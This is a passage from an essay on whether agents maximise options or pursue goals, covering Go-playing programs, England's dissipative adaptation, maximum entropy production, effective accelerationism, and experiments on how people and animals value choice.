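Even the proportion of wins is only an estimate of how good a move is against best play. Suppose move C loses only if the opponent makes one particular reply. Random play produces that reply one time in ten, but a good opponent always chooses it. As the simulations continue, the program chooses that reply more often for the opponent, and its estimate of C's value falls. Gelly and colleagues report that, with enough simulations and a suitable setting, the standard version of the method finds the best move. It would then pick a move with a single winning line over one with many,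 provided that only the single line still won against the opponent's best play.

Gelly and colleagues make one remark that favours Wissner-Gross. They write that it is worth steering towards positions "with many available winning strategies" because real opponents make mistakes. A player with several ways to win can still win if one of them fails. But the method counts only ways to win, and having many ways to lose does not help.

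The search also has a feature that looks like curiosity. To avoid giving up on a move after a few unlucky games, the program adds a bonus to W/N that is larger for moves it has tried less often:

C × √(ln(all simulations from this position) / simulations of this move)

Here C is a constant that the programmer chooses. Suppose that after 100 simulations the program has won 48 of 80 games with one move and 10 of 20 with another. With C = 1, the scores are 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so it tries the second move next. The bonus is meant to improve the estimates of W/N by changing which games the program simulates. In MoGo, one of the leading programs, the best value of C was zero. MoGo also learned about a move from simulated games in which either side played it later, so it gained little from deliberately trying neglected moves.

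The method was a great advance, though the programs were not yet as strong as the 2013 claims suggest. The best older programs had ranked at 6 kyu, an amateur grade, on a popular Go server. By the time of Gelly and colleagues' article, the program Zen had reached 4 dan, in the top 5% of the server's players. Programs had beaten professionals in even games on a 9 × 9 board, but on the full board they had done so only with a head start of at least six stones. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, still called programs "by far weaker than the best human players".

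### Learning from wins and losses

Programs overtook the best human players by learning to judge positions. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at the AI company DeepMind, describes his first Go program in the *David Silver* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. The program played against itself, learned which patterns of stones predicted a win or a loss, and chose moves that led to the winning patterns.

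AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict experts' moves from records of human games. It then played against versions of itself for a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a second neural network learned to predict the winner from the position. AlphaZero used no human games. It started with only the rules, played itself, and trained one network to predict both the final result and the moves that its tree search would favour. The designers made some of its moves random during training so that it would meet more kinds of position and get better at winning, and they removed that randomness for matches.

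Later programs are also designed to win. KataGo, an open-source Go program, adds a small reward for the margin of points to the reward for winning. *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive* (2024) reports that Leela Chess Zero repeated AlphaZero's success in chess, and that Stockfish improved substantially by adding neural networks to its hand-tuned evaluation. Slater was right that mobility deserved a place in a chess program. Stockfish's hand-tuned evaluation had included it, but the developers adjusted its weight according to whether the program won more test games.

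Skilled Go players value something like options. Silver describes a trade-off between securing territory now and building "influence", meaning stones placed where they will help win territory later. A player who is behind may keep the position complicated, while one who is safely ahead often does better to settle it. A program that maximises its chance of winning will do the same, giving up points and possibilities if a simpler position is more certain to win. Counting options doesn't explain why play should change with the score, because the number of points on the board doesn't depend on who is ahead.

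When readers debated Wissner-Gross's ideas online in 2013, one suggested that controlling the options in Go is fairly similar to winning. Another replied that the difference between the two is crucial, and called the principle a limited heuristic. Participants also suggested a possible fix, which was to forbid passing and suicidal moves and have the player minimise the opponent's possible moves.

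The repair works surprisingly well near the end of a game. Black can legally play on a single empty point inside a secure black group, but the same move would be suicide for White. If neither player may pass, the one with more of these points can keep moving longer, so counting spare moves comes close to counting territory. Early in the game, the count gives almost no guidance because nearly every point is open to both players. Even at the end, the repair works only because the new rules make having moves nearly the same as having territory.

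### Reversing who wins

We can separate having options from winning by keeping every legal move in a game but reversing the result, so that whoever would have won now loses. An agent that counts legal moves or future positions has no reason to play differently, so in the example with three moves it chooses A under both rules. A program that compares W/N switches from C to A, because the proportions of continuations won become 80%, 40% and 10%.

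Results from Murphy's tournament allow a rough version of this test. The random player and the one that restricts its opponent both choose moves without regard to who wins, so they would play the same games under reversed rules. The expected 71% score for restricting the opponent would become 29%. The rule helps in chess because leaving the opponent without moves is usually close to checkmate, and it would hurt in reversed chess for the same reason.

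The lowest-placed player in the tournament shows the effect of changing a program's goal. It uses Stockfish, at its weakest setting, to judge the position after each legal move, then makes the move that is best for its opponent. Its rating of 189 is far below that of random play, so it is good at losing. It would be even better at losing if Stockfish's search did not assume that both players will try to win on later moves. In one game, it reached a position where its only legal move was checkmate, so it won. A program whose search also aimed to lose would have planned to avoid that position.

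In Losing Chess, players try to get rid of their pieces, and a player who can capture must do so. The forced captures mean that the game is not an exact reversal of ordinary chess, but the best play is still very different. In 2017 Mark Watkins proved that White can always win by first moving the king's pawn one square, an opening that strong players seldom choose in ordinary chess.

A strict option maximiser chooses moves that maximise the number of future game positions. Checkmate ends the game and leaves no further positions for either side, so this agent would avoid giving checkmate as carefully as it avoided suffering it. Slater's measure avoids this problem by subtracting the opponent's moves, which builds in part of the aim of chess, but it would still need an extra rule to distinguish checkmate from stalemate.

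### The player's life outside the game

A defender of the option-first view can reply, as in the tunnel argument, that we should count the options winning opens up in the player's wider life, rather than those on the board. If the rules were reversed, those options would go to the side that would have lost under the original rules, so the player would change strategy. On this count, both explanations predict the same change, so the reversed game no longer distinguishes between them.

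The reply is reasonable for a professional, and we can test it by changing what a win leads to. In a knockout tournament only the winner plays another round, while in a league both players play again. An option maximiser should therefore have a stronger reason to win a knockout game than a league game with little effect on the standings. If players tried just as hard in both, the defender would have to identify another benefit of winning and say how large it was before seeing the players' moves.

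AlphaZero has no life outside the game. After each training game it started another, whether it had won or lost, and a win gave it no extra moves in the next one. The reward of +1 for a win explains why it plays at one point on the board rather than another. Its designers' careers may explain why they built a program to win at Go, but they don't explain its choice of moves.

Selection during training does not avoid this problem, because DeepMind chose what to select for. When training AlphaGo Zero, the program between AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind replaced the current network only when a new one won at least 55% of the games between them. It could as easily have kept the networks that lost. AlphaZero also learned to win without such contests between networks.

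A designer could still make an option maximiser play well by arranging for a win to lead to more options. One participant in the 2013 debate said that anyone who can supply an entropy maximiser with entropy can get it to do something else by offering entropy as a reward. For example, an occupancy agent would have a reason to win if only winners could play again, and a reason to lose if only losers could. The other participant asked what advantage this has over directly maximising what we want. In Go, the agent's play might be more varied when several moves were equally safe, but the designer would still have to specify which result counts as a win.

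## Whether physics drives matter towards goals

AlphaZero tries to win because its designers rewarded winning, but nobody rewarded the first living things. Some physicists and writers think their goals arose instead from the flow of energy through matter. On this view, sunlight, lightning or chemical fuel pushed matter towards arrangements that absorb energy well, then towards life, and eventually towards creatures with goals. Unlike the causal entropic force, this account uses thermodynamic entropy, so if correct it would explain goals thermodynamically.

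The best-known version is the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation. Dissipating energy means turning it from a usable form, such as motion or chemical fuel, into heat. England's argument starts from a result about why some events never happen in reverse.

### Heat and reversibility

A book that falls off a shelf slightly warms the floor. The laws of motion also allow the reverse, in which the floor's molecules happen to push together and throw the book back up. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks related the odds of such a reversal to the heat released:

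probability of the reversed path / probability of the path = exp(−Q / k_B T)

Here Q is the heat that the process releases and T is the temperature of the surroundings. A process that releases 3 k_BT of heat is about 20 times as likely as its reverse. A one-kilogram book falling one metre releases more than 10²¹ k_BT, so nobody will ever see the reverse happen.

Crooks's relation compares the probability of a path with that of its own reversal, not with that of other paths. A house fire releases so much heat that the ashes never turn back into a house. Yet most houses never burn down, because the heat a fire would release does not make the fire likely.

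### The price of a copy

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, extended the relation from single paths to broad conditions such as "one bacterium" and "two bacteria", each of which covers a vast number of molecular arrangements. The harder a change is to reverse, the more entropy it must create. For anything that copies itself, England derived the bound

entropy created per copy ≥ ln(g/δ)

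in units of Boltzmann's constant. Here g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies, and δ is the rate at which a new copy falls back into the ingredients it came from.

England applied the bound to an RNA molecule that doubles its numbers every hour. Its chemical bonds last about four years, so each copying reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and it releases about 10. DNA lasts about 30 million years, so copying it at the same speed would require 16, more than the same reaction releases. England suggested that RNA's fragility may therefore have been an advantage early in the history of life.

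The bound limits growth without causing it. A replicator that releases more heat could grow faster, but so could one that is simpler or falls apart sooner. England estimated that the bacterium *E. coli* releases less than six times the minimum heat for its rate of division. His 2012 draft put the figure at less than three, which shows how much it depends on rough estimates. He added that the bound might allow *E. coli* to grow far faster while releasing the same heat. Other factors limit its growth, such as the speed of its slowest chemical reactions.

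*Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived England's general relation from different assumptions and judged its physical basis to be serious. The dispute is over what the bound implies about living things. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, points out that δ covers only copies that turn back into exactly what went into them, including carbon dioxide. It is therefore not a death rate, because a dead bacterium leaves waste. About 5 in every 10,000 *E. coli* die per generation. With that number in place of δ, the bound requires only 7.6 k_BT per division, less than a cell gets from one molecule of ATP, its chemical fuel. The real figure is more than 40 billion times higher, so the bound barely constrains the growth and death of bacteria.

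Kolchinsky also argues that no replicator could have the steady rates of copying and reversion that England's formula assumes. Suppose a molecule forms from its ingredients 1,000 times as fast as it reverts to them under given conditions. Thermodynamics requires the same ratio for every route between ingredients and molecule, with or without help from existing copies. If ten molecules a second reverted without help, 10,000 a second would form without help. A molecule that often reverted by itself would therefore form by itself far more often, and copying would hardly matter.

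### Which outcome is likelier

A replicator's minimum heat does not explain why replicators, or any other organised structures, should appear. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, took up that question. They considered matter in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature while an outside force, such as a varying electric field, does work on it. Starting from condition I, the matter might end up in condition II or condition III. Perunov and colleagues showed that the logarithm of the odds of II over III is the sum of four differences between them:

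1. **Disorder.** An outcome is likelier if more molecular arrangements belong to it.
2. **Ease of return.** An outcome is likelier if the matter could easily go back, because low barriers speed up travel in both directions.
3. **Average dissipation.** An outcome is likelier if the matter gives off more heat on the way there.
4. **Fluctuation.** An outcome is less likely if that heat varies a lot from one path to another.

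Dissipative adaptation rests on the average dissipation and the penalty for fluctuation. If two outcomes are equally disordered and equally easy to return from, the more likely one has the larger value of average dissipation minus the penalty. Suppose the paths to outcome II always release 3 k_BT of heat, while those to III release either nothing or 10 k_BT, with equal probability. The average for III is higher, at 5 k_BT, but subtracting its penalty of 4.3 k_BT leaves 0.7 k_BT. Outcome II is therefore about ten times as likely, although it dissipates less on average. Perunov and colleagues state that their result does not predict that matter will maximise its average dissipation.

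In Perunov and colleagues' simplest example, a particle sits in the middle of three hollows in a row. With no outside force, it is equally likely to hop left or right. An outside force then raises and lowers the left-hand hollow and the barrier in front of it together. The particle tends to hop left when the barrier is low, and it gives off heat as it drops into the lowered hollow. If the barriers are normally 6 k_BT high, it hops left about 20 times as readily as right when the left-hand barrier is lowest, and nearly five times as readily over a whole cycle. The example is contrived, as Perunov and colleagues acknowledge, because the barrier and the hollow have to move together so that returning to the middle is equally hard from either side.

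In larger systems, how much energy matter absorbs depends on its arrangement. A child on a swing goes higher if someone pushes in time with the swing, and a cluster of molecules absorbs more energy from a force that matches its natural frequency. That energy can carry the cluster over a barrier it would not otherwise cross, into a new arrangement. Once the cluster has given the energy off as heat, it is unlikely to go back. Over time, the arrangement of matter may therefore come to reflect the force that drove it, even if nothing reproduces.

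But the extra dissipation happens while the system is reaching an outcome and need not continue afterwards. A wine glass that resonates with a singer's note may absorb enough energy to break, and its fragments no longer resonate. The equation is also hard to use for forecasting. Perunov and colleagues concede that finding the chances of return seems to require knowing the rate of every possible change, and that with those rates one could simulate the whole system instead.

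### Simulations and robots

Researchers have since looked for the effect in simulated matter. Kachman, Owen and England (2017) simulated reactive particles shaken by a periodic force. The particles formed structures that resonated with the force, and the extra energy they absorbed helped to stabilise them. In the same year, Horowitz and England simulated a randomly connected network of chemical reactions that could access a strong energy source only at rare combinations of concentrations. In the long run, the network tended towards states in which the driving from this source was extreme. Nobody selected either system for its ability to absorb energy, so matter can become tuned to its surroundings without reproducing. It is harder to say how often this happens outside simulations, because the researchers chose both the chemistry and the driving force.

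Chvykov and colleagues (2021) put small robots with flapping arms inside a ring, where the robots could move only by pushing against one another. With suitable flapping patterns, the group settled into orderly, repeating movements. The researchers explained this with "rattling", a measure of how randomly the group's arrangement changes as the arms flap. The group tends to stay in an arrangement with low rattling because there is little random motion to knock it out, even if other arrangements would dissipate more energy. The movements also changed with the flapping pattern, which the experimenters had programmed.

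Later work makes a general tendency towards high dissipation look less likely. *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022) describes some driven systems that avoid energy and others that seek it. *Low-dissipation self-assembly protocols of active sticky particles* (2022) used simulated evolution to find the least dissipative way to make 70% of 750 particles clump into a solid. When there was plenty of time, the best method was to let the particles drift together, which produced little entropy. Self-propulsion, which produced more, was worth using only when time was short. The same kind of order can therefore form with much or little dissipation.

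Physicists continue to develop the idea, for example in *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026), which concerns a two-state quantum system in contact with its surroundings. Others try to control dissipation. *Steering Active-Colloid Assembly by Biasing Dissipation* (2026) reports that without such control, self-assembling systems still tend to form random components that are not adapted to their environment. The researchers biased the dissipation to make self-propelled particles form a structure the researchers had chosen, just as designers chose the goal for the programs that play Go.

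Even a structure that did tune itself to a force would have a goal only in a loose sense. It might reach the same resonance from many starting points, but a marble released anywhere in a bowl also ends up at the bottom, and saying that the marble wants to be there adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity.

### The maximum entropy production hypothesis

According to a bolder hypothesis, a system with energy flowing through it settles into the state that produces entropy fastest. The second law of thermodynamics does not imply this, because it does not specify how fast entropy must increase.

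A common example is a pan of water on a stove. Under gentle heating, heat moves slowly up through still water, but stronger heating makes the water circulate, which carries heat much faster. Whether circulation raises entropy production depends on what we hold fixed. In the table, circulation carries three times as much heat for the same temperature difference.

| Water | Heat flow | Bottom | Top | Entropy production |
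|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 100 W | 350 K | 300 K | 0.048 W/K |
| Circulating, same temperatures | 300 W | 350 K | 300 K | 0.143 W/K |
| Circulating, same heat flow | 100 W | 317 K | 300 K | 0.018 W/K |

If a thermostat fixes the temperatures at the top and bottom of a pan of water, circulation triples entropy production. If the stove instead supplies a fixed amount of heat, circulation cools the bottom of the pan and cuts entropy production by more than half. The water circulates in both cases, so a drive to produce entropy cannot explain circulation in general.

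Supporters have tried to derive the hypothesis from deeper principles. The physicist Roderick Dewar started from the rule that we should assume the most spread-out probabilities consistent with what we know. Critics reply that he needed special constraints that may not hold in general, and that physicists have no agreed definition of thermodynamic entropy far from equilibrium. Ilya Prigogine had earlier proved that some systems *minimise* entropy production, a result Dewar treats as a special case. *A Thermodynamic Approach towards the Question "What is Cellular Life?"* (2020) argues that self-replication is consistent with the maximum principle and likens its chemical reactions to the currents in a heated fluid. This consistency is weak support, though, because changing the stove can make the pan of water fit or violate the principle.

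### Do organisms reproduce in order to make entropy?

The writer Tim Tyler makes this hypothesis the foundation of biology. The biologist Richard Dawkins asked what a divine engineer would have tried to maximise in designing living creatures, and answered that it was the survival of DNA. In *God's Utility Function*, Tyler answers that it was entropy production, an idea he traces to Alfred Lotka in 1922. Trees grow tall to reach sunlight first, and so turn it into heat sooner. Tyler treats genes as details of how organisms do this. He prefers entropy production to DNA survival because it explains about the same things in biology and also applies to flames and crystals.

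In an online debate about the idea, one reader asked whether Earth generates much more entropy than Venus. Earth probably produces somewhat more per square metre, but mainly because Venus's bright clouds reflect about three quarters of the sunlight that reaches the planet. The sunlight a planet absorbs becomes heat whether or not plants use it first. A dark forest absorbs more light than pale sand, as Tyler's argument requires, but bare black rock can absorb as much as a forest.

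The same reader noted that grazing animals keep much of the world's grassland short, which reduces photosynthesis. Tyler's side replied that animals have also extended life's reach underground, and eventually led to oil drilling and nuclear power. On this view, ecosystems use up the available energy "to the best of their ability". That qualification makes the hypothesis very hard to test, because its defenders can say that life was not yet able to use whatever energy remains.

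Another objection was that almost anything an organism does creates entropy, so calling entropy production its utility function is like saying that falling objects value being close to large masses. The reply was that falling also produces entropy, so the more general principle makes a separate claim about masses unnecessary. But a principle that applies equally well to falling rocks, flames and foxes cannot explain why only the fox chases the rabbit.

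Tyler also appeals to expected utility theory, saying that when a system seems to maximise two quantities, we can look for the one it really maximises. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not give us such a quantity, because it leaves open what a utility function depends on. To choose between DNA and entropy, we need a case in which maximising one would lead to different behaviour from maximising the other.

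Tyler concedes that living things store energy, for example as fat, against future shortages, which a process blind to the future would not do. He treats this as foresight that allows more entropy production later. However, a hibernating bear cuts its entropy production for months and may use the energy it saves to raise cubs. The effect on the bear's number of descendants explains the saving directly, but to explain it by entropy production, one first has to estimate how much heat all those descendants will give off.

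### From thermodynamics to accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a political movement whose supporters want technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. In 2022 one of its founders, writing as Beff Jezos, cited England's work as the movement's physical basis in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. According to the notes, the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into more entropy. The notes describe evolution as a special case of this principle, intelligence as a faster form of the same adaptation, and markets as a form of intelligence. The movement therefore aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.

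The word "exponentially" seems to come from Crooks's relation, where the exponential gives the ratio between the probability of a process and that of its reversal. Undoing a civilisation molecule by molecule would be very hard, but so would undoing a house fire. When Perunov and colleagues compare two different futures, the result also depends on how disordered each future is and how easily each could return to the starting state, and both factors can make a dead planet the more likely outcome.

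*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's mathematics but argues that it cannot support these conclusions. Its example is a tree sealed off with its soil so that only light and heat can pass. Sunlight turns into heat at about the same rate whether it lands on living leaves or bare soil, so dissipation gives the tree no advantage, and the tree eventually dies and rots.

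Mercury is much smaller than Earth but so close to the Sun that it receives roughly the same total amount of sunlight, yet it has no life. Whether life can arise depends on temperature, water and chemistry. England's equation accounts for these through its terms for disorder and ease of return, which nobody can calculate for a planet. We would have to study the chemistry first, after which the equation would add little.

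Extending the argument to the whole universe fails for another reason. England's derivation assumes an outside force that supplies usable energy, as the Sun does for Earth, but as far as anyone knows, the universe has no such outside supply. If producing entropy were what mattered, black holes would also do it far better than civilisations. Dropping the dry matter of one *E. coli* into a black hole of the Sun's mass would create about 10²⁰ times as much entropy as growing the bacterium did.

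An accelerationist could give up the universal law and claim only that intelligence helps the things that have it find energy, and that things that find energy often spread. This is plausible, and human history offers some support for it. But it is a claim about competition between things that reproduce or grow, and it does not depend on England's equation. It also has exceptions, since bacteria have no intelligence and still outnumber us.

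### A tendency is not a reason

Even if the bias towards greater intelligence were real, it would not follow that anyone should help it along. For most of history a large share of children died young, and people were right to resist this. The LessWrong post adds that the supposed bias cannot be very strong if we can choose whether to follow it. Someone who falls out of an aeroplane, by contrast, cannot choose whether gravity affects them.

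One participant in the debate over Tyler's view tested the moral claim with an extreme case. Aliens offer to blow up a distant star, harming nobody, if you will torture some children for their amusement. The explosion would create far more entropy than the children or their descendants ever could, but nobody decent would accept. That refusal counts against treating entropy as a guide to what people want, but not against the factual hypothesis. Tyler's side insisted that it was only describing how living systems behave.

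The accelerationist notes describe matter as converting energy into "utility", which mixes a physical claim with a claim about value. We can measure how much energy a factory uses with physics alone, but whether its products are worth having depends on the preferences of whoever will use them.

### Natural selection as the source of goals

Natural selection explains the origin of goals without a general drive to dissipate energy. It requires things that copy themselves, differences between them, and copies that inherit those differences. A bacterium that swims towards sugar will usually leave more descendants than one that swims at random, so sugar-seeking spreads. After enough generations, this process produces animals that look for food, avoid predators and protect their young. It also explains why a parent who runs into a burning house for their own child might not do so for a stranger's,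 since their own child carries their genes. A drive to dissipate energy doesn't explain this difference, because both children give off much the same heat.

The two accounts make different predictions. Suppose two strains of bacteria divide equally fast, but one burns twice as much food to do it. A drive to maximise entropy production should favour the wasteful strain. Natural selection should favour neither strain while food is unlimited, but it should favour the efficient one when each cell has to live on its own small store of food.

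Selection can nevertheless produce high dissipation as a side effect. Ravasio, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order*, studied the enzymes that copy DNA. Some of these proofread, using extra energy and time to cut out wrong letters. A wrong letter stalls the enzyme, which may then take up to 1,000 times as long to add the next one. Selection for speed could therefore favour proofreading, although biologists usually assume that it evolved because accuracy is useful. Suppose an enzyme that doesn't proofread copies 1,000 letters at one second each and makes ten errors, each of which adds a delay of 500 seconds. It needs 6,000 seconds in total. A proofreading enzyme that takes two seconds per letter but makes only one error needs 2,500.

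Ravasio and colleagues simulated the evolution of such an enzyme, starting from a random network of seven chemical states and selecting only for speed. The enzyme became faster, but it also became more accurate and used more energy. In laboratory data on 213 variants of a real enzyme, they found that the more active variants also tended to make fewer errors. In a second simulation, cells divided as soon as they had built a structure of a certain size, however badly ordered. Selection for speed again produced order, because the cells evolved a way to take apart misshapen structures that had stopped growing.

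These results leave less for dissipative adaptation to explain. Ravasio and colleagues contrast their explanation with the view that all physical systems tend to evolve dissipative structures. In their explanation, copying comes first, and energy use rises because it happens to speed up copying. How the first replicators arose remains unexplained. Dissipative adaptation may help there, since it does not require anything to reproduce, but a structure that can copy itself is still a long way from one that looks for food.

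Natural selection does not explain every goal directly. It can explain why people enjoy contests, but not why they care about chess in particular. It also does not make spreading genes the goal of the animals it produces, as the example of the hungry mouse shows.

### Costs that apply to every goal

Physics does limit what any agent can do. Under Landauer's principle, which England notes is closely related to his own bound, erasing one bit of memory at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. An agent with a finite memory has to erase old information to make room for new, so it cannot keep learning about its surroundings without releasing heat.

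Holding a system in a state it would not otherwise stay in also dissipates energy. Chennakesavalu and Rotskoff (2021), in *Probing the Theoretical and Computational Limits of Dissipative Design*, derived a bound that relates how close an outside controller can bring a system to a chosen target to how much energy the control dissipates. They also trained reinforcement learning programs to steer the system. A program can learn a better way to steer, but it cannot avoid producing entropy. Dissipation can also increase when time is short, as it did for the sticky particles, which needed self-propulsion to assemble quickly.

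These limits explain why almost any agent needs a supply of energy, and so why agents with very different goals may compete for the same fuel. They do not favour one goal over another. A computer, for example, uses about as much electricity searching for the best chess move as for the worst.

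## Evidence from people, animals and language models

People usually want a choice because one option may be better than the others. Researchers test whether people also value choosing for its own sake by offering them a choice that cannot improve the result. Someone who cares only about the result should be indifferent to the offer, while someone who likes having options should take it.

### Choices that bring no extra reward

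Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, gave 58 people a computer task of this kind. On each trial, they could pick one of two images or accept a third picked by the computer. Practice rounds had taught them how often each image paid a reward. In one version, the computer's image and one of the other two always paid, and the remaining image never did. The extra option was useless and there was nothing left to learn, yet people chose to pick for themselves in 66% of trials. When the rewards were less certain, they did so in 62% to 65%.

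In a second experiment with 36 people, the better of the two images gave a reward 75% of the time. When the computer's image also gave a reward 75% of the time, people opted to choose for themselves in 68% of trials. This fell to 49% when the computer's image gave a reward 85% of the time, and to 39% at 95%. Munuera and colleagues estimated that people would be indifferent at 88%, so they would accept a chance of reward about 13 percentage points lower in order to choose for themselves.

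The option-first view predicts this preference, unlike a utility function over money alone. But a utility function that adds 0.13 for having a choice fits equally well, just as adding regret to the outcomes removes Allais's puzzle.

The results are harder to reconcile with the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for using its options. An agent that values both reward and the entropy of its choices would value the pair of images at 0.88 only if α, the weight on entropy, were about 0.45. It would then pick the worse image a quarter of the time. Judging by their winnings in the first experiment, people facing similar odds picked the worse image only about 4% of the time. They seem to have liked having a choice without wanting to vary what they chose.

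That sounds more like empowerment, but only if we count which image appears as an outcome. In one version, every image paid half the time, so choosing gave people no control over the reward, but they still preferred to choose. Munuera and colleagues found that 28% of participants were sensitive to the worst result a free choice could bring, and became less keen on choosing as the risk rose.

In *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, Leotti and Delgado (2011) measured people's brain activity while they waited to choose. Participants said they liked a symbol announcing a coming choice more than one announcing no choice, although the two led to similar winnings. They also had more activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in motivation, when they expected to choose. This is good evidence that the prospect of choosing is pleasant, but it doesn't explain why. Choosing usually gets people something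 better in daily life, so they may have learned to enjoy the prospect of it.

### Pigeons and monkeys

Animals show similar preferences. Voss and Homzie (1970) found that rats preferred a path with a choice of routes to a direct path, although both led to the same place. In *Freedom and knowledge* (1975), Catania found that pigeons preferred a stage with two working keys to a stage with one.

Pigeons preferred free choice to forced choice even when both offered the same number of keys. Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for free choice over forced choice in pigeons*, lit four keys in each stage to rule out a preference for seeing more keys. Green keys could produce food and red keys could not. The free-choice stage had three green keys and one red, while the forced-choice stage had one green and three red. Cerutti and Catania (1997), in *Pigeons' preference for free choice*, tested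 whether the birds just wanted a larger area to peck. Area affected their preference but did not fully explain it.

Both stages have four keys, so an agent that counts possible pecks has no reason to prefer either stage. The pigeons' preference for the stage where three keys give food, rather than one, makes sense only if we count the ways of getting food. An occupancy agent with an energy store could share this preference because it needs food to keep acting. So could an ordinary food-seeker that sometimes pecks carelessly, because a careless peck is more likely to give food when three keys work.

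The value of the options matters too. In a 1981 experiment by Hayes and colleagues, pigeons liked having a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later if the small reward was a reasonable alternative, but otherwise preferred having only the larger one available. Addessi (2010) describes a similar limit in Suzuki's work with long-tailed macaques. The monkeys preferred three options to one when two of the three were as good as the single option and one was worse, but they took the single option when two of the three were worse. An agent that considered only the number of options would have taken the three both times.

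*Do monkeys choose to choose?* (Perdue, Evans and colleagues, 2014) reports the most careful of the monkey experiments, with six capuchins and five rhesus monkeys. Each monkey had to complete the same four computer tasks for food pellets. By moving a cursor to one of two icons, it could either choose the order of the tasks or have the computer set it. The computer's order was random in some experiments and copied the monkey's own most recent order in others. The table shows how many monkeys chose the order themselves significantly more than half the time, over about 480 decisions with each pair of icons.

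| Alternative to choosing the order | First pair of icons | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random order | 7 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| The monkey's own last order | 1 of 11 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With the third pair, the monkeys chose the task order themselves about 80% of the time when the alternative was a random order. Four tasks can come in 24 orders, so a random order leads to futures as varied as a free choice does. An agent that valued only variety would be indifferent between the two, and would prefer a random order to a copy of its last one. The monkeys' behaviour fits a wish for control better than a wish for variety, but Perdue and colleagues acknowledge that it also fits a wish to do favourite tasks first and get food sooner.

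The last round of that experiment removed that explanation by copying the monkey's own order, and most of the effect disappeared. On average, the rhesus monkeys chose for themselves 58% of the time and the capuchins 48%. The review *Choice, control, and animal welfare* reports that the monkeys kept their preference for choice in this condition, but only some of them did.

Perdue and colleagues write that no monkey preferred to have the order set for it, but their statistical test could detect only a preference for choosing. With the first pair of icons in the copied-order experiment, a capuchin called Logan chose for itself only 23% of the time, which would almost never happen by chance. Logan may have preferred not to choose, or just liked the other icon. If monkeys have favourite icons, that could also account for some of the apparent preferences for choice, though it would hardly explain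 why all 11 monkeys preferred choosing to a random order with the third pair.

### Paying to keep doors open

In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) studied options that disappear if people neglect them. Players had 100 clicks to spend in a computer game with three rooms. Each click inside a room paid three cents on average, in every room, and switching rooms used up a click. For some of the 157 players, a door shrank whenever they clicked elsewhere and vanished after 15 such clicks. These players switched rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for players whose doors stayed open. Switching lost them 14% of what they could have earned, compared with 8% for the others.

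Some of this may have been sensible exploration, since players didn't know what the rooms paid. In a second experiment with 105 people, Shin and Ariely let some players practise and told others that the rooms paid the same on average. Both groups moved less, but the shrinking doors still made a similar difference. In a third experiment with 86 people, the effect persisted when each move cost three cents.

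The results so far fit the option-first view, because a player who wanted only money would have stayed in one room once it was clear that the rooms paid the same. But players might keep a door open to be able to use it later, or because they dislike seeing it vanish. To separate these motives, Shin and Ariely ran a fourth experiment with 91 players, some of whom could reopen a vanished door with a single click. If reopening was free, a door's vanishing didn't limit what a player could do. The rooms now paid slightly different amounts, to give players a reason to settle on one.

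| What happens to neglected doors | Average number of moves |
|---|---|
| They stay open | 6.1 |
| They vanish for good | 12.8 |
| They vanish, but reopening is free | 10.4 |
| They vanish, and reopening costs 6 cents | 13.0 |
| They vanish, and reopening costs 30 cents | 12.1 |

A player who wanted to keep future options open should have moved about six times when reopening doors was free. Players moved more than ten times, and the price of reopening made no clear difference. Shin and Ariely had predicted beforehand how players would behave if they wanted flexibility and how they would behave if they disliked loss, and the results favour a dislike of loss. With about 18 players per condition, a desire for flexibility could still account for a small part of the effect. A utility function that values choice doesn't explain the result either, because players had the same options whether doors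 stayed open or reopened for free. It would need to include a dislike of vanishing doors instead.

Capuchins seem to behave similarly. The animal welfare review describes an experiment by Perdue and Brown in which monkeys occasionally picked the icon they liked less, apparently to stop it from shrinking away. Both icons gave the same amount of food on average, so the monkeys lost little by saving one. A version in which they could bring back a vanished icon without penalty would show whether they, too, dislike the loss itself.

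### Empowerment in an alchemy game

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analyses data from the online game Little Alchemy 2, because laboratory tasks offer few options. Players start with earth, air, fire and water and combine elements in pairs to make new ones, such as lava from earth and fire. The game has 720 elements, but only about 1.3% of the possible combinations make anything. It gives no rewards, yet the 29,493 players in the data tried nearly 4.7 million combinations.

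Brändle and colleagues studied a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. They defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help to make, which is 83 for "human" and one for "alien". They compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried. Empowerment and a preference for rarely used elements both predicted the choice, with coefficients of 0.38 and 0.22 respectively. Players were also more likely to keep playing after making an empowering element.

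A combination can be empowering only if it succeeds, so players might just have been looking for combinations that work. To check this, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failed choices only with failed alternatives. Empowerment still predicted what players chose, but its coefficient was only 0.08, or 0.12 with another method of separating empowerment from success. The effect is real, but much of the original estimate may reflect players' hope of making anything at all.

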